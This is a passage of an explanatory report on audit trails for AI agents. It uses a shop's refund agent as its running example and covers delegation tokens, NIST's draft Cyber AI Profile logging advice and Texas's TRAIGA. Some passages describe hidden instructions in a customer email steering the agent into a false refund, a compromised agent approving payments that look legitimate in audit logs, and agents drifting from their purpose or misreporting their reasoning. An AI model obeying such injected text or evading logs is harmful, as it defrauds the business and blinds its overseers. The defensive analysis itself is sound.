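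The shop runs the login server that signed the token, so an outsider can rule out backdating only if the shop registered the token's hash with an independent transparency service before the payment. Even then, the token would not prove that the manager agreed, because only the server signed it. API Evangelist's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* calls the standard "the machinery an agentic system needs to answer who authorized an action", but this is true only if the server's record of the grant is accurate. Stronger non-repudiation would require the manager to sign the grant with a key that the shop does not hold.

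### A proposal for richer credentials

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with credentials designed for agents. Their framework has three tokens: one identifies the user, another identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits, and a delegation token links the two and specifies what the agent may do. A service could then refuse a type of agent it considers unsuitable, even if the user has granted permission. The token in the refund example provides only the agent's name.

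The paper also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can inspect. The support manager might write, "Settle complaints about broken goods, up to $200". Software can turn the amount into an exact rule, but a payment service cannot check whether a coffee machine is broken, so the rule it enforces would allow refunds the manager never intended. The paper presents a design without evidence from a deployment, so it does not show how often such translations would go wrong.

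### Surveillance

An identity system that makes every action traceable can also help its operator monitor people. If agents request a new token for each task, the authorisation server accumulates a list of the services they contacted, when, and for whom. For the shop, this list would also be a detailed record of the manager's working day. For a consumer whose agent makes medical appointments and buys books, it would reveal much more. *Visibility into AI Agents* argued for agent identifiers and activity logs but also raised concerns about privacy and the concentration of power.

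The risk grows if every service receives the same identifier, because companies can then combine their records. OpenID Connect already allows a server to give each service a different identifier for the same person. The payment provider might know the manager only as "7c41", while the shop keeps the link to user 4127 and reveals it in a dispute. This reduces tracking between companies, but the bank needs the shop's cooperation to identify the manager, and the shop itself can still monitor the manager.

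This seems a reasonable trade-off for most refunds, because the payment provider needs to know that the shop authorised the payment but rarely which employee did.

### Authority and intent

A valid token shows that an agent had permission, but the person who granted it may not have wanted the particular action. Suppose hidden instructions in the customer's email persuade the support agent to refund a machine that arrived intact. The manager's permission is genuine, the amount is within the limit, and both agents appear in the chain. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, similarly warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs.

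A reader commenting below the NIST post notes that after someone grants permission, the agent may switch tools, find other data or delegate the work. Every authorisation along the way can be valid even though the run no longer matches the original purpose. Flanagan accordingly treats an agent's "intent and mission" and its identity as separate parts of an authorisation system. Asking the agent to log its intent, as the concept paper suggests, would help only a little, since an agent's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

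The shop could instead ask the manager to approve every refund. But NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without reading, much as attackers wear people down with repeated login prompts until they accept one. So an approval is better evidence if the log also records what the manager's screen showed and how many other requests the manager had just approved. For example, sixty approvals in ten minutes would suggest that the manager examined very few of them.

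NIST also mentions "flight plans", which let a person approve a set of actions in advance. If the shop kept the approved plan, an investigator could compare it with what the agents did. A refund outside the plan would be good evidence that the manager had not intended it. The manager would find it harder to deny responsibility for a refund that the plan covered, unless the plan was as vague as "settle complaints".

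## The NIST Cyber AI Profile: what its logging and lineage entries say

In its agent identity project, NIST asked the public how companies should log what agents do. NIST makes recommendations in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which goes through its general cybersecurity framework entry by entry and adds advice about AI. The claim that NIST calls for verifiable audit trails is based on the advice about logs and the origin of data.

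### A draft laid over an existing framework

The profile is based on the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, voluntary guidance that NIST published in 2024. The framework lists 106 outcomes, called Subcategories, that a security programme should achieve, grouped under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each outcome has a code. For example, PR.PS-04 belongs to the platform security part of Protect, and its full text is "Log records are generated and made available for continuous monitoring". Each organisation decides which events to log, in what detail and for how long.

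For most Subcategories, Megas and colleagues add general considerations about AI, followed by three columns. The Secure column covers protecting the AI systems an organisation uses. Defend covers using AI for cyber defence, such as an agent that sorts security alerts, and Thwart deals with attackers who use AI. Each column has a priority, from 1 for the most urgent outcomes to 3 for "foundational" ones, which still matter but can wait. Megas and colleagues call the ranking "a subjective exercise" and expect organisations to adjust it. Where AI changes nothing, they write only that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

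The document is an initial preliminary draft, and NIST warns in the introduction to the tables that it may change significantly. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and the next step is an initial public draft. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and linked only to the December 2025 text. The "SI" in the page's title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directed federal agencies to use that term instead of "AI".

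### Which column applies to the shop

Megas and colleagues list customer service among their examples for Secure, so the shop should read that column for its support agent, together with the general considerations. The Defend column would matter only if the shop also used AI to protect its network. Yet much of the draft's strongest wording about records is under Defend:

| Subcategory | Secure (priority) | Defend (priority) |
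|---|---|---|
| PR.PS-04, log records | Log new metrics and parameters, such as detection thresholds (1) | Log requests, responses and whether responses matched policy; consider protection from tampering (1) |
| DE.CM-09, monitoring of software and data | Track actions taken by AI (1) | Watch for odd behaviour, such as unexpected file writes (1) |
| DE.CM-01, monitoring of networks | Log AI traffic separately from other traffic (2) | Check that agents remain effective (1) |
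| DE.CM-06, monitoring of outside providers | Nothing specific to AI (1) | Monitor outside AI services that defence tools call (2) |
| ID.AM-07, data inventories | Maintain the provenance of AI datasets (1) | Know where data is and what protection it needs (1) |
| RS.AN-03, root cause of an incident | New expertise and tools may be necessary (1) | Analyse model logs and provenance data (1) |
| RS.AN-07, incident data | Track dataset versions and training settings (1) | Preserve logs, inputs, outputs and "decision chains" (2) |

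PR.PS-04 also has priority 1 under Thwart, so it is one of the few Subcategories with top priority in all three columns. A vendor can accurately say that NIST's draft treats logging as urgent, but the logging recommendations differ between columns, and those in the shop's column are the vaguest about what an agent did. They mention "inference time parameters", settings that apply while the model runs, such as its temperature. Knowing the temperature wouldn't help an investigator find out which customer's order the agent had opened.

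The two Defend recommendations under PR.PS-04 are narrower than they look in the table. The profile lists the advice to log requests and responses among its "sample opportunities" for using AI in defence, just after a suggestion that AI could scan logs for unusual events. It isn't clear whether Megas and colleagues mean the defensive AI's own log or the logs it scans.

The other recommendation is "Consider protecting logs from tampering". According to the guide to reading the tables, considerations under Defend relate only to the opportunities listed beside them. On a strict reading, the advice is for companies that use AI to analyse their logs. Protecting the support agent's log in the same way would make sense, and a security team might well do so, but that would go beyond the draft.

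The word "consider" also makes the advice weak. A company could follow it by discussing tamper protection and deciding against it. Elsewhere the draft switches between "need", "should" and "may" without defining them. Its glossary is blank, so "decision chains" is undefined too. The phrase could refer to a sequence of tool calls or to the model's written reasoning, which are very different kinds of evidence.

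### How much of the refund the log would show

The closest thing to a request for an audit trail in the Secure column is under DE.CM-09, where Megas and colleagues write that "new monitoring is needed to track actions taken by AI" because AI can create data and run its own code. Monitoring does not always leave a record, since software can check each action as it happens without keeping the details. However, one of the controls listed for this entry concerns generating audit records, so some kind of log seems to be intended.

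The Cyber AI Profile adds that organisations "may" monitor inputs and outputs, and that standard practices apply to AI activities a human initiated. In the refund example, it is hard to tell whether a human initiated the activity. A customer's email started the run and a manager had authorised the agent in advance, but neither chose the payment.

If the shop followed only the Secure column, its log might look like this:

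```
09:14:04  support-agent-12  model     call            temperature=0.2
09:14:05  support-agent-12  database  POST /query     200
09:14:09  support-agent-12  payments  POST /refunds   200   amount=180.00
```

This improves on the original log by naming the agent, but it still fails the completeness test because it leaves out the same details of the query and the email.

The general considerations under DE.CM-06 could fill most of that gap. For AI applications that rely on third-party services, they recommend: "Use logging to show requests, responses, metadata, and relevant metrics." If the shop rents its model from an outside company, every model call is a request to a third party. Logging those calls would preserve the email, the order details and the model's choice of tool, which the ordinary log lacked.

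That makes DE.CM-06 more useful to the shop than PR.PS-04, even though PR.PS-04 is the entry about logs. But if the shop moved the same model to its own server, the advice in DE.CM-06 would no longer cover the prompts. The advice is also only one sentence in an entry about monitoring suppliers, and none of the SP 800-53 controls listed beside it is an audit control. In the Secure column, Megas and colleagues write that the methods of monitoring providers stay the same, so AI raises no special considerations.

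The profile's reference lists also include advice on fuller logging. Under DE.CM-09, the Secure column cites "AI Telemetry Logging", an entry in ATLAS, a catalogue by the non-profit MITRE of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. The entry recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models. But Megas and colleagues describe such references as supplementary material that organisations may find useful, so an organisation could follow the profile without adopting this recommendation.

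DE.CM-01 recommends logging an AI system's network traffic separately from other traffic, so that investigators can tell whether a human or an AI caused an event. Though the draft doesn't mention it, this log could also expose actions that the agent's harness left out, because network equipment can keep the log without relying on the harness. If the traffic is encrypted, the log would usually show that the agent contacted the payment service and when, but not the amount. A connection with no matching entry in the agent's log would still be a good reason to investigate.

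The profile covers only cybersecurity. Many of these entries apply when hidden instructions in an email cause a false refund, because that is a security incident. If the agent misreads $18 as $180, there is no attacker, and the shop could reasonably conclude that little of the profile applies, even though the customer's bank would want the same record in both cases.

### Who acted, and for whom

The draft is stronger on attribution. Under PR.AA-01, the general considerations recommend giving AI systems unique, traceable identities and credentials. The entry has priority 1 in the Secure column, which adds that "Organizations need traceability between AI systems and their actions". These recommendations would rule out the borrowed login that made the manager appear to have issued the refund, and probably the key that six agents shared. Keyfactor fairly reports that the draft emphasises traceable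 identities.

The draft is less helpful about the person behind the agent. GV.RR-02, which covers roles and responsibilities, includes advice to make a human responsible for an AI system's actions. The shop could do this with one line in a policy document that names the support manager. That line would establish who is responsible for the agent, but not who authorised a particular refund or whether the support agent had passed the job to another agent. None of these entries recommends recording the chain of delegation that an OAuth token can hold.

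DE.CM-01 also relies on the assumption that an event is either human or AI in origin. A related entry, ID.AM-03, divides network traffic into human, automated, AI and external. Both schemes help spot an agent that behaves strangely. But a refund that an agent made under a manager's authority has both a human and an AI origin, so a log needs separate fields for the manager and the agent.

### Lineage of training data

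ID.AM-07 is the entry closest to data lineage, and it has priority 1 under Secure. Its outcome is an inventory of data and metadata. Megas and colleagues recommend maintaining the provenance of AI datasets and recording how data changes in memory while a model trains. One reason is that unexplained changes to a dataset may be a sign of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.

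For the shop, this would help if it had trained its own model on old support emails. It would not connect customer record 77 to the refunds that depended on it, because that link involves run-time data. RS.AN-07 also deals mostly with training. Its Secure column covers the dataset version, training date and settings used, although the general considerations list "inputs" as an example of new metadata to capture.

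One passage under ID.AM-07 could apply to run-time data. Megas and colleagues note that some requirements, such as consent and use agreements, travel with data, and that sharing it may call for extra care, even when it stays inside the organisation but serves a different purpose. An agent that copies details from an order record into an email is arguably sharing data in this way. But a company could take care over consent without logging which record's details went into which email.

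The Defend column of ID.AM-03 recommends maintaining representations of AI data flows, including the paths that requests to a model take. Such a map shows where data can go, but not where it actually went at 09:14 that morning, which lineage for the refund would have to show. An investigator could still use the map to work out which systems to check.

The draft is more useful to an investigator who wants to repeat a model call. The general considerations for ID.RA-07 recommend version control for any change to an AI system's hardware, software, configuration or training data. PR.PS-01 also recommends scrutinizing settings as closely as the software itself. The draft mentions prompts only under Defend, so the shop would have to decide for itself to keep old versions of the agent's instructions.

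### The controls that NIST lists, and two that it leaves out

Beside each Subcategory, Megas and colleagues list controls from SP 800-53, NIST's much more detailed catalogue of security measures. Its audit controls have codes that begin with AU. These are the ones most relevant to an agent's log:

| Control | What it covers | Listed under PR.PS-04 |
|---|---|---|
| AU-02 | Choosing which events to log | Yes |
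| AU-03 | The content of each record, including the event, time, place, source, outcome and identities involved | Yes |
| AU-06 | Reviewing and analysing records | Yes |
| AU-07 | Searching and summarising records without altering the originals | Yes |
| AU-09 | Protecting records from unauthorised access, change and deletion | No |
| AU-10 | Non-repudiation | No |
| AU-11 | Keeping records for a period the organisation sets | Yes |
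| AU-12 | Generating the records | Yes |

The listed controls would improve the shop's log. AU-03 covers the identities of everyone associated with an event, which could include the manager as well as the agent. AU-11 covers retention but leaves the period to the organisation, and the draft doesn't suggest one for AI.

The two missing controls, AU-09 and AU-10, bear most directly on the claim about verifiable records. Megas and colleagues copied the lists unchanged from NIST's general mapping between the two documents, so the omissions don't show that NIST considered these controls for AI and rejected them. AU-09 does appear under PR.DS-10, an entry about protecting data in use. AU-10 does not appear under any of the logging, monitoring or incident entries discussed here.

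AU-09 would require the shop to protect its logs and to alert someone if it detects unauthorised access, changes or deletions. Restricting access to the logs might satisfy the basic version. Optional enhancements include write-once storage, a copy on a separate machine, and cryptographic protection such as a hash chain or signature. NIST's standard sets of controls, called baselines, include the cryptographic enhancement only for high-impact systems, where a security failure could cause severe or catastrophic harm.

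Even the full version of AU-09 is aimed at *unauthorised* changes. It would help the shop catch an intruder, or an employee who changed $180 to $80 to hide a theft. But if the shop's owner ordered the change, it would arguably be authorised. The bank needs protection from changes the owner orders, so AU-09 meets the integrity test but not the test of whether an outsider can verify the log.

AU-10 comes closer, since it calls for "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on an individual's behalf, performed certain actions. An agent that issues refunds under a manager's authority fits that description well. SP 800-53 mentions digital signatures and message receipts as ways to provide the evidence, and an outsider can check both. But the organisation chooses which actions the control covers, and the baselines include it only for high-impact systems. The shop could also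 sign a false record with its own key.

The framework's own text offers some protection without these controls. PR.DS-01 calls for protecting the integrity of stored data, which includes logs. RS.AN-07 calls for preserving the integrity and provenance of incident data. The shop could meet the second outcome by copying its log when it discovers an incident, computing a hash of the copy and giving the hash to an outside investigator. That would protect the copy from then on, but if someone had already altered the refund entry, the copy would contain the false version.

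RS.AN-06 also concerns recorded actions and the integrity of those records, but the actions are those of the people investigating an incident. It would cover the analyst who examined the agent's log, but not the agent.

### What the agent overlays say so far

NIST is working on more specific guidance for agents in a separate project, which develops overlays, or selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to particular uses. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, proposes five use cases, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. The project was called COSAiS until October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with the September order.

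The page, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists no overlay for agents, so NIST has no agent guidance yet on AU-09 or AU-10. The most detailed text on the page is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued in January for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will break down. According to the outline, the volume on agents will be the last in the series, and all volumes will be final in 2027 if resources allow. NIST planned to issue the first two drafts by the end of June 2026, but the October page lists neither, so the schedule appears to have slipped.

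The outline suggests some of what an agent overlay might contain. Its proposed controls include AU-02 and AU-06 but not AU-09 or AU-10, although NIST says the list is incomplete. The omission of AU-09 matters less because NIST assumes that organisations using the overlay already have the moderate baseline, which includes AU-09 in its basic form but not AU-10 or cryptographic protection for logs. If NIST keeps this assumption for agents and adds nothing, a company could follow the overlay fully and still be able to rewrite its log. NIST has said that it will revisit the assumption.

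Two other proposed controls might be more useful for agents. SR-04 covers the provenance of systems, their components and associated data. SA-08(22), on accountability and traceability, is a design principle that security-relevant actions should be traceable to the person or entity they were performed for. This is closely related to the delegation question the profile leaves open. So far, NIST has proposed both controls only for predictive AI, which usually makes forecasts rather than acting on someone's behalf.

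There is little sign that the next version of the profile will include more about logs. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) describes the January discussion of the draft. The main themes in its abstract are governance, the profile's stability over time, attack surfaces, consistent terminology, guidance for specific risks, and AI-enabled defence; logging is not among them.

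The wording could still change. NIST (2026) planned three online sessions for spring 2026 and said the first would discuss clearer phrasing for the priorities and considerations. Moving the sentence about tampering to the general considerations and replacing "consider" with "should" would make a real difference to the shop.

### What a company would have to do

The profile creates no express duty for the shop. It is voluntary and still a draft, and its closing appendix lets each organisation choose its own priorities, so a company can drop a whole column. The overlays will also be optional for private companies, and NIST says that organisations may use "as many – or as few" of their suggestions as they find useful.

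The case for a practical need is stronger. Suppose the shop has committed itself to the Cybersecurity Framework, perhaps because a large customer insisted. One of the framework's outcomes, RS.AN-03, is to establish what happened during an incident and find the root cause. If an attacker tricks the support agent into paying false refunds, the shop cannot do this without the text of the emails, the records the agent retrieved and the calls it made. RS.AN-03 therefore justifies a much more detailed log than the Secure column of PR.PS-04 describes.

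This argument supports completeness, attribution and some lineage, but not verifiability. Because the shop is investigating its own incident, it can rely on an ordinary log if it has protected that log from the attacker. It doesn't need a transparency log with outside witnesses to learn what went wrong.

An outsider's ability to check the record becomes valuable when the shop has to convince somebody else. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, suggests that the profile could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs judging whether a company took enough care. That possibility is the best reason to take the vendors' claim seriously, and it has precedents. Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives businesses a defence against certain data breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably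 conform to a recognised framework, and it names NIST's. The Texas act also refers to a NIST framework, though not to this one.

Federal procurement is another possible route, because agencies must apply SP 800-53 controls to their own systems and many pass requirements on to their suppliers. A company that runs an AI agent for a federal agency may therefore have to meet AU-09, and also AU-10 if the system is high-impact. That obligation would come from the contract and the baselines, which already covered logs before the AI profile was written.

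Private contracts could have the same effect. Megas and colleagues suggest using the profile to communicate expectations to vendors and partners, and a customer could make those expectations contract terms. If the payment provider's contract required the shop to "conform to the Cyber AI Profile", the shop would have a legal obligation, but only to follow the draft as worded, including its advice to consider protecting some logs from tampering. A payment provider that wanted a log it could verify would do better to have the contract require signed records, a copy held by an independent company and a minimum retention period.

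## Texas's TRAIGA: records as a defence

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA), passed as House Bill 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike NIST's profile, which is voluntary, it is a statute with penalties of up to $200,000 per violation. It does not require anyone to log what an AI system does. The case for keeping logs depends on how the attorney general investigates companies and how companies can defend themselves.

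### Whom the act covers and what it prohibits

The act applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The shop's support agent fits this definition. If the shop deploys it for use in Texas, the shop is a "deployer", even if its office is in another state.

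The list of things a private company may not do with AI is short, and every item depends on intent:

| Prohibited conduct | Required state of mind |
|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | The company deploys the system in a way that "intentionally aims" at this |
| Infringing constitutional rights | This is the company's sole intent |
| Unlawfully discriminating against a protected class, such as a race or religion | The company intends to discriminate |
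| Producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes | This is the company's sole intent |
| Simulating sexual conversation while impersonating a child | The company develops or distributes such a system intentionally |

The act also bans government bodies from social scoring and some biometric identification. Government bodies must tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, and health care providers must tell patients. The act does not require proof that this notice was given, but a clinic would be wise to keep it.

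The act also provides that a disparate impact (a worse result for one group) is not enough by itself to show intent to discriminate. This limits how useful an agent's log is as evidence, because the log mostly records results, and the relevant intent is that of the people who built or deployed the agent.

Legislators had considered a broader bill. The caption of Capriglione's earlier *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 1709) covered "regulation and reporting" on the use of AI by businesses and state agencies, but the enacted bill's caption leaves out reporting. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, notes that the legislature removed a broad risk-assessment regime before enactment, and warns against spending money on "documentation nobody asked for". The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, finds that the act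 imposes far fewer and narrower obligations than Colorado's AI law. This history makes it hard to argue that the act implies a general duty to keep records.

### What the attorney general can demand

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, apart from some follow-up sanctions by licensing agencies. Customers cannot sue under it. An investigation under the act starts when a consumer files a complaint on the attorney general's website. The attorney general may then send the company a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. The act lists eight things the attorney general may request:

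| Request | What would answer it | Does it need records of actual runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits | A high-level description | No |
| Type of data used to train or program the system | A description, probably from the model's supplier | No |
| Categories of input data | A high-level description, such as "customer emails and order records" | No |
| Outputs | A high-level description, such as "replies and refund requests" | No |
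| Metrics used to evaluate performance | Whatever metrics the company uses | Only to calculate or check the figures |
| Known limitations | A list of them | No, though test and incident reports would support it |
| Monitoring and safeguards after deployment | A high-level description, including how a deployer deals with problems | No, though records could show that the monitoring took place |
| Other relevant documentation reasonably necessary for the investigation | Existing documents | Yes, if the investigation turns on particular runs and the company has logged them |

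The shop could answer most of this in a few pages. Neither request about data calls for data lineage, since "order records" is a category and would not show the attorney general which order led to which refund. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* also describes the information as "high-level". *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025), from another law firm, Skadden, treats the list as guidance on the types of records companies should maintain. That is sensible advice if it means keeping an up-to-date file of descriptions.

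The last request is the one that could cover the agent's log. The act adopts Texas's procedure for antitrust investigations, set out in Justia's *Civil Investigative Demands* (2023). This procedure covers electronic recordings, and the attorney general can also demand written answers and testimony under oath. However, the attorney general can demand only what would be discoverable in a Texas lawsuit, and a company can ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand. A sole proprietorship or partnership with gross income of $5 million or less does not have to produce documents, and this exemption probably carries over to TRAIGA.

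The procedure covers documents in a company's "possession, custody, or control". It does not require the company to have created any, so a company with no log of an agent's run could truthfully say so.

Texas requires someone at the company to swear that it has produced everything requested, whereas a transparency log would provide a mathematical proof of completeness. A good log would make the oath safer to give, because the person swearing could check that no record had disappeared. But the oath covers only records that the company has, so it does not guarantee that the agent logged every action.

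The act also made one small change to Texas's privacy law. A company that processes personal data on another company's behalf must help that company meet security requirements, and this duty now expressly covers personal data that an AI system collects, stores or processes. The processing company might use access logs to do this, but the amendment does not mention them.

### Sixty days to cure, and the penalties

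If the attorney general decides that a company has violated the act, they must send it a written notice identifying the provisions involved, then wait 60 days before suing. The company can prevent the suit if, within that time, it cures the violation and sends a written statement that it has done so, has supplied "supporting documentation" of how, and has changed its policies as needed to prevent a repeat.

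This is the closest the act comes to requiring a private company to produce a record. To avoid a lawsuit, the company must document the correction, but not the agent's ordinary work. The shop could supply the old and new instructions, the date of the change and some test results. Records of runs after the change would make its statement more convincing, and the shop could use them to check whether the correction had worked. A company that breaches its statement faces a penalty for the breach itself.

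| Type of violation | Civil penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable, or a breach of the written statement | $10,000 to $12,000 each |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 each |
| Continued | $2,000 to $40,000 per day |

The act does not define "curable" or specify whether fifty wrongly refused refunds would be one violation or fifty. If a court found them uncurable, the minimum penalty would be $80,000 if they counted as one violation and $4 million if they counted as fifty. A state agency that licenses the company can also suspend or revoke its licence or impose a penalty of up to $100,000, but only after the company is found in violation and the attorney general recommends action.

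### The defences, and where NIST comes in

A company is not liable if another person used its AI system in a prohibited way. A model's supplier could use this defence if the shop had written discriminatory instructions for the agent. A log of who wrote each instruction would then help the supplier and hurt the shop.

A company is also not liable if it discovers the violation itself in one of four ways:

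- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- through testing, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave;
- by following guidelines from the relevant state agencies;
- through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognised AI risk framework.

The act names one framework, NIST's profile for generative AI, and also accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, presents the profile as a companion to NIST's general AI risk framework of 2023.

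Under the act, complying with NIST's framework only qualifies a company's internal review for this defence, and the review must still find the violation. A company that followed the framework perfectly but never noticed the discrimination could not use the defence. Several vendors describe it as broader than this. Modulos' *TRAIGA Compliance Guide* (2026) calls it a "safe harbor" for organisations that substantially comply with NIST's framework. GLACIS counts framework compliance as a separate defence and says it creates a presumption of reasonable care. That presumption is in a different subsection and applies to everyone, whether or not they follow a framework. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright more accurately describes the protection as one for companies that discover potential violations through their own efforts.

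The act also does not require the discovery to come before the attorney general's notice, and this part of it does not require the company to stop the violation. Read literally, it would protect a company that found discrimination in a test and let it continue, though a court might well refuse to apply it that way.

The meaning of "substantially complies" is also unclear. NIST wrote its AI risk framework for voluntary use, so a company has to use its own documents, such as policies, risk assessments and test reports, to argue that it complies. Few of these record individual agent actions. Modulos recommends an audit trail of "governance decisions and approvals", which is much narrower than a log of every tool call.

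The company must follow the most recent version of the generative AI profile, which may change. The web version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has a notice that the main framework is being revised. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A revised framework could lead to a revised profile, so a company should record which version of the profile it followed and when.

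The Cyber AI Profile probably does not qualify as a comparable framework. It comes from NIST and deals with risks to AI systems, but it is a preliminary draft limited to cybersecurity. KPMG (2026) notes that NIST designed it to complement the AI risk framework and expects organisations to use them together. A company accused of discrimination would gain little by showing that it had protected its agent from hackers. The final version might help in a case about a security failure, but a security failure alone would rarely violate the act, because violations depend on intent. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is a stronger candidate.

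### A complaint about refunds

Suppose the shop is in Texas, and a customer complains to the attorney general that its agent discriminates against people of Vietnamese origin. Suppose also that between January and June the agent refused 30% of the refund claims written in Vietnamese but only 10% of those written in English. The gap could be a disparate impact, which would not be enough by itself to prove a violation. Texas would need evidence that the shop intended to discriminate and that the discrimination broke another state or federal law, because the act bans only *unlawful* discrimination.

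An audit trail could first show which instructions the agent had received. If the shop kept every version with its date and author, an investigator might find that each one contained the same rule to refuse any claim without a photo of the damage, and that the rule made no reference to language or origin.

The inputs might then explain the gap. Suppose the shop's automatic message asking for a photo went out only in English, and fewer Vietnamese-speaking customers sent one. An investigator could compare only the claims with photos. If the agent refused 10% of those in both languages, the photo rule would probably explain the gap. The investigator could also translate some of the refused claims into English and rerun the model calls.

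The record of corrections matters most for the defences. If a monthly test revealed the gap on 3 March, and the shop translated the message and reopened the refused claims two days later, it could argue that it had discovered the problem through testing. It could also use the same documents to support a statement that it had cured any violation.

None of this would prove that the shop did not intend to discriminate. The owner might have chosen the photo rule because it would exclude Vietnamese-speaking customers and said so only in a private message, and the agent's log would look the same. An investigator looking for intent would therefore want the shop's emails and meeting notes at least as much as the agent's tool calls.

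### How the same trail could hurt the shop

Now suppose the log contains an extra instruction, added under the manager's login: "Ask for more proof when the customer writes in Vietnamese." This is strong evidence of intent. Records of who added each instruction can protect an innocent manager, but here they make it hard for the manager to deny writing it, and a digital signature would make it harder.

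The log could also hurt the shop without any such instruction. If the manager opened the test report on 3 March but left the agent unchanged until 20 June, the log would show 109 days of inaction. The attorney general could argue that the shop had accepted the result and chosen to continue, although knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it. If a court agreed and treated this as a continued violation, the daily penalties would total between $218,000 and $4.36 million. The log would provide the dates for that calculation and the number of customers refused.

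The agent's written reasoning is a further risk, because it might contain a sentence such as "customers writing in Vietnamese often make false claims". That sentence would not establish the shop's intent, and might not even explain the agent's decision, but it would still look bad in court, especially if an employee had read it and done nothing.

Under the procedure in Justia, anyone who destroys, alters or hides documents to evade a demand commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in the county jail, or both. Before a demand arrives, the shop can set a retention period and delete old records on schedule, but it should stop deleting them when it expects a dispute. The procedure restricts what the attorney general may disclose, but customers who sue under other civil rights laws could seek the same log directly from the shop.

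Keeping logs is probably worth the risk for a company that means to treat its customers fairly and acts on what it finds. Texas would have to prove intent, and a shop without logs would give it less evidence to work with. But the attorney general could still question employees and obtain their emails, and the shop would have lost its best means of explaining an innocent gap. It would also be less likely to find the gap in March, when correcting it would be inexpensive. A company that keeps logs but never reads them collects evidence of what it could have known without discovering anything itself.

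### Does the defence need cryptography?

GLACIS promises that its cryptographic receipts, witnessed by an independent network, will substantiate "all five affirmative defense grounds". Modulos claims only that the defence requires auditable evidence and that tracking compliance in spreadsheets "creates audit risk".

The act does not mention hashes, signatures or independent witnesses. A company can defend itself with ordinary business records and the testimony of the people who made them, as in other cases. Receipts for every refund would not show why the shop adopted its photo rule, whether its tests were any good, or whether it substantially complied with NIST's profile.

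Cryptography could help prove the date of a discovery. If the shop ran its test in July, after the notice came, it would have an obvious motive to backdate the report to 3 March. To rule out backdating, the shop could register a salted hash of the report with an outside transparency service on the day it finished the report. It could do the same for each new version of the agent's instructions. That might mean a few dozen registrations a year, whereas under GLACIS's approach, the shop would obtain a receipt for every decision. Emailing the report to an outside lawyer would work nearly as well as registering it.

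TRAIGA in effect introduces recordkeeping, as the law firm alert described earlier concluded, but only for a modest set of documents. A company needs to be able to describe its system, and to document a correction if it wants to use the cure period. In Texas, detailed logs of agent actions help only as evidence, and verifiable logs are slightly stronger evidence.

### Enforcement so far

Texas appears to have taken no public enforcement action under TRAIGA by early December 2026, and to have issued no official guidance on what records would support a defence. The codified chapter, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, shows no amendments since the act took effect. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

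Texas has pursued AI companies under other laws. In August 2025, before TRAIGA took effect, Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation of two chatbot developers and issued civil investigative demands under consumer protection law, according to the law firm Hudson Cook. On 23 October 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the petition has two counts, one under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under a law on children's online safety. Neither count is under TRAIGA, even though Texas alleges that ChatGPT promotes self-harm, which is close to the first item on TRAIGA's list.

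TRAIGA's intent requirement may be why Texas sued under its deceptive practices law instead. Under TRAIGA, the state would have had to show that OpenAI deployed ChatGPT in a way that intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm, and to give the company 60 days to cure the violation. Under the deceptive practices law, it can focus on what OpenAI told the public. That law's penalties are lower, at up to $10,000 per violation, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*.

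The suit fits a pattern of enforcement under existing laws. Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) lists cases against or settlements with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox under consumer protection laws in the previous year. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) reports that state attorneys general in general are relying on existing laws in the same way.

The shop may therefore be more likely to face a demand about its advertising than about its intent. If its website promises that the agent "treats every customer the same", Texas could ask whether that was true. The 30% and 10% refusal rates would then be directly relevant, and the agent's log would be the obvious place to look for them.

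## California's SB 53: incident reports and retained documents

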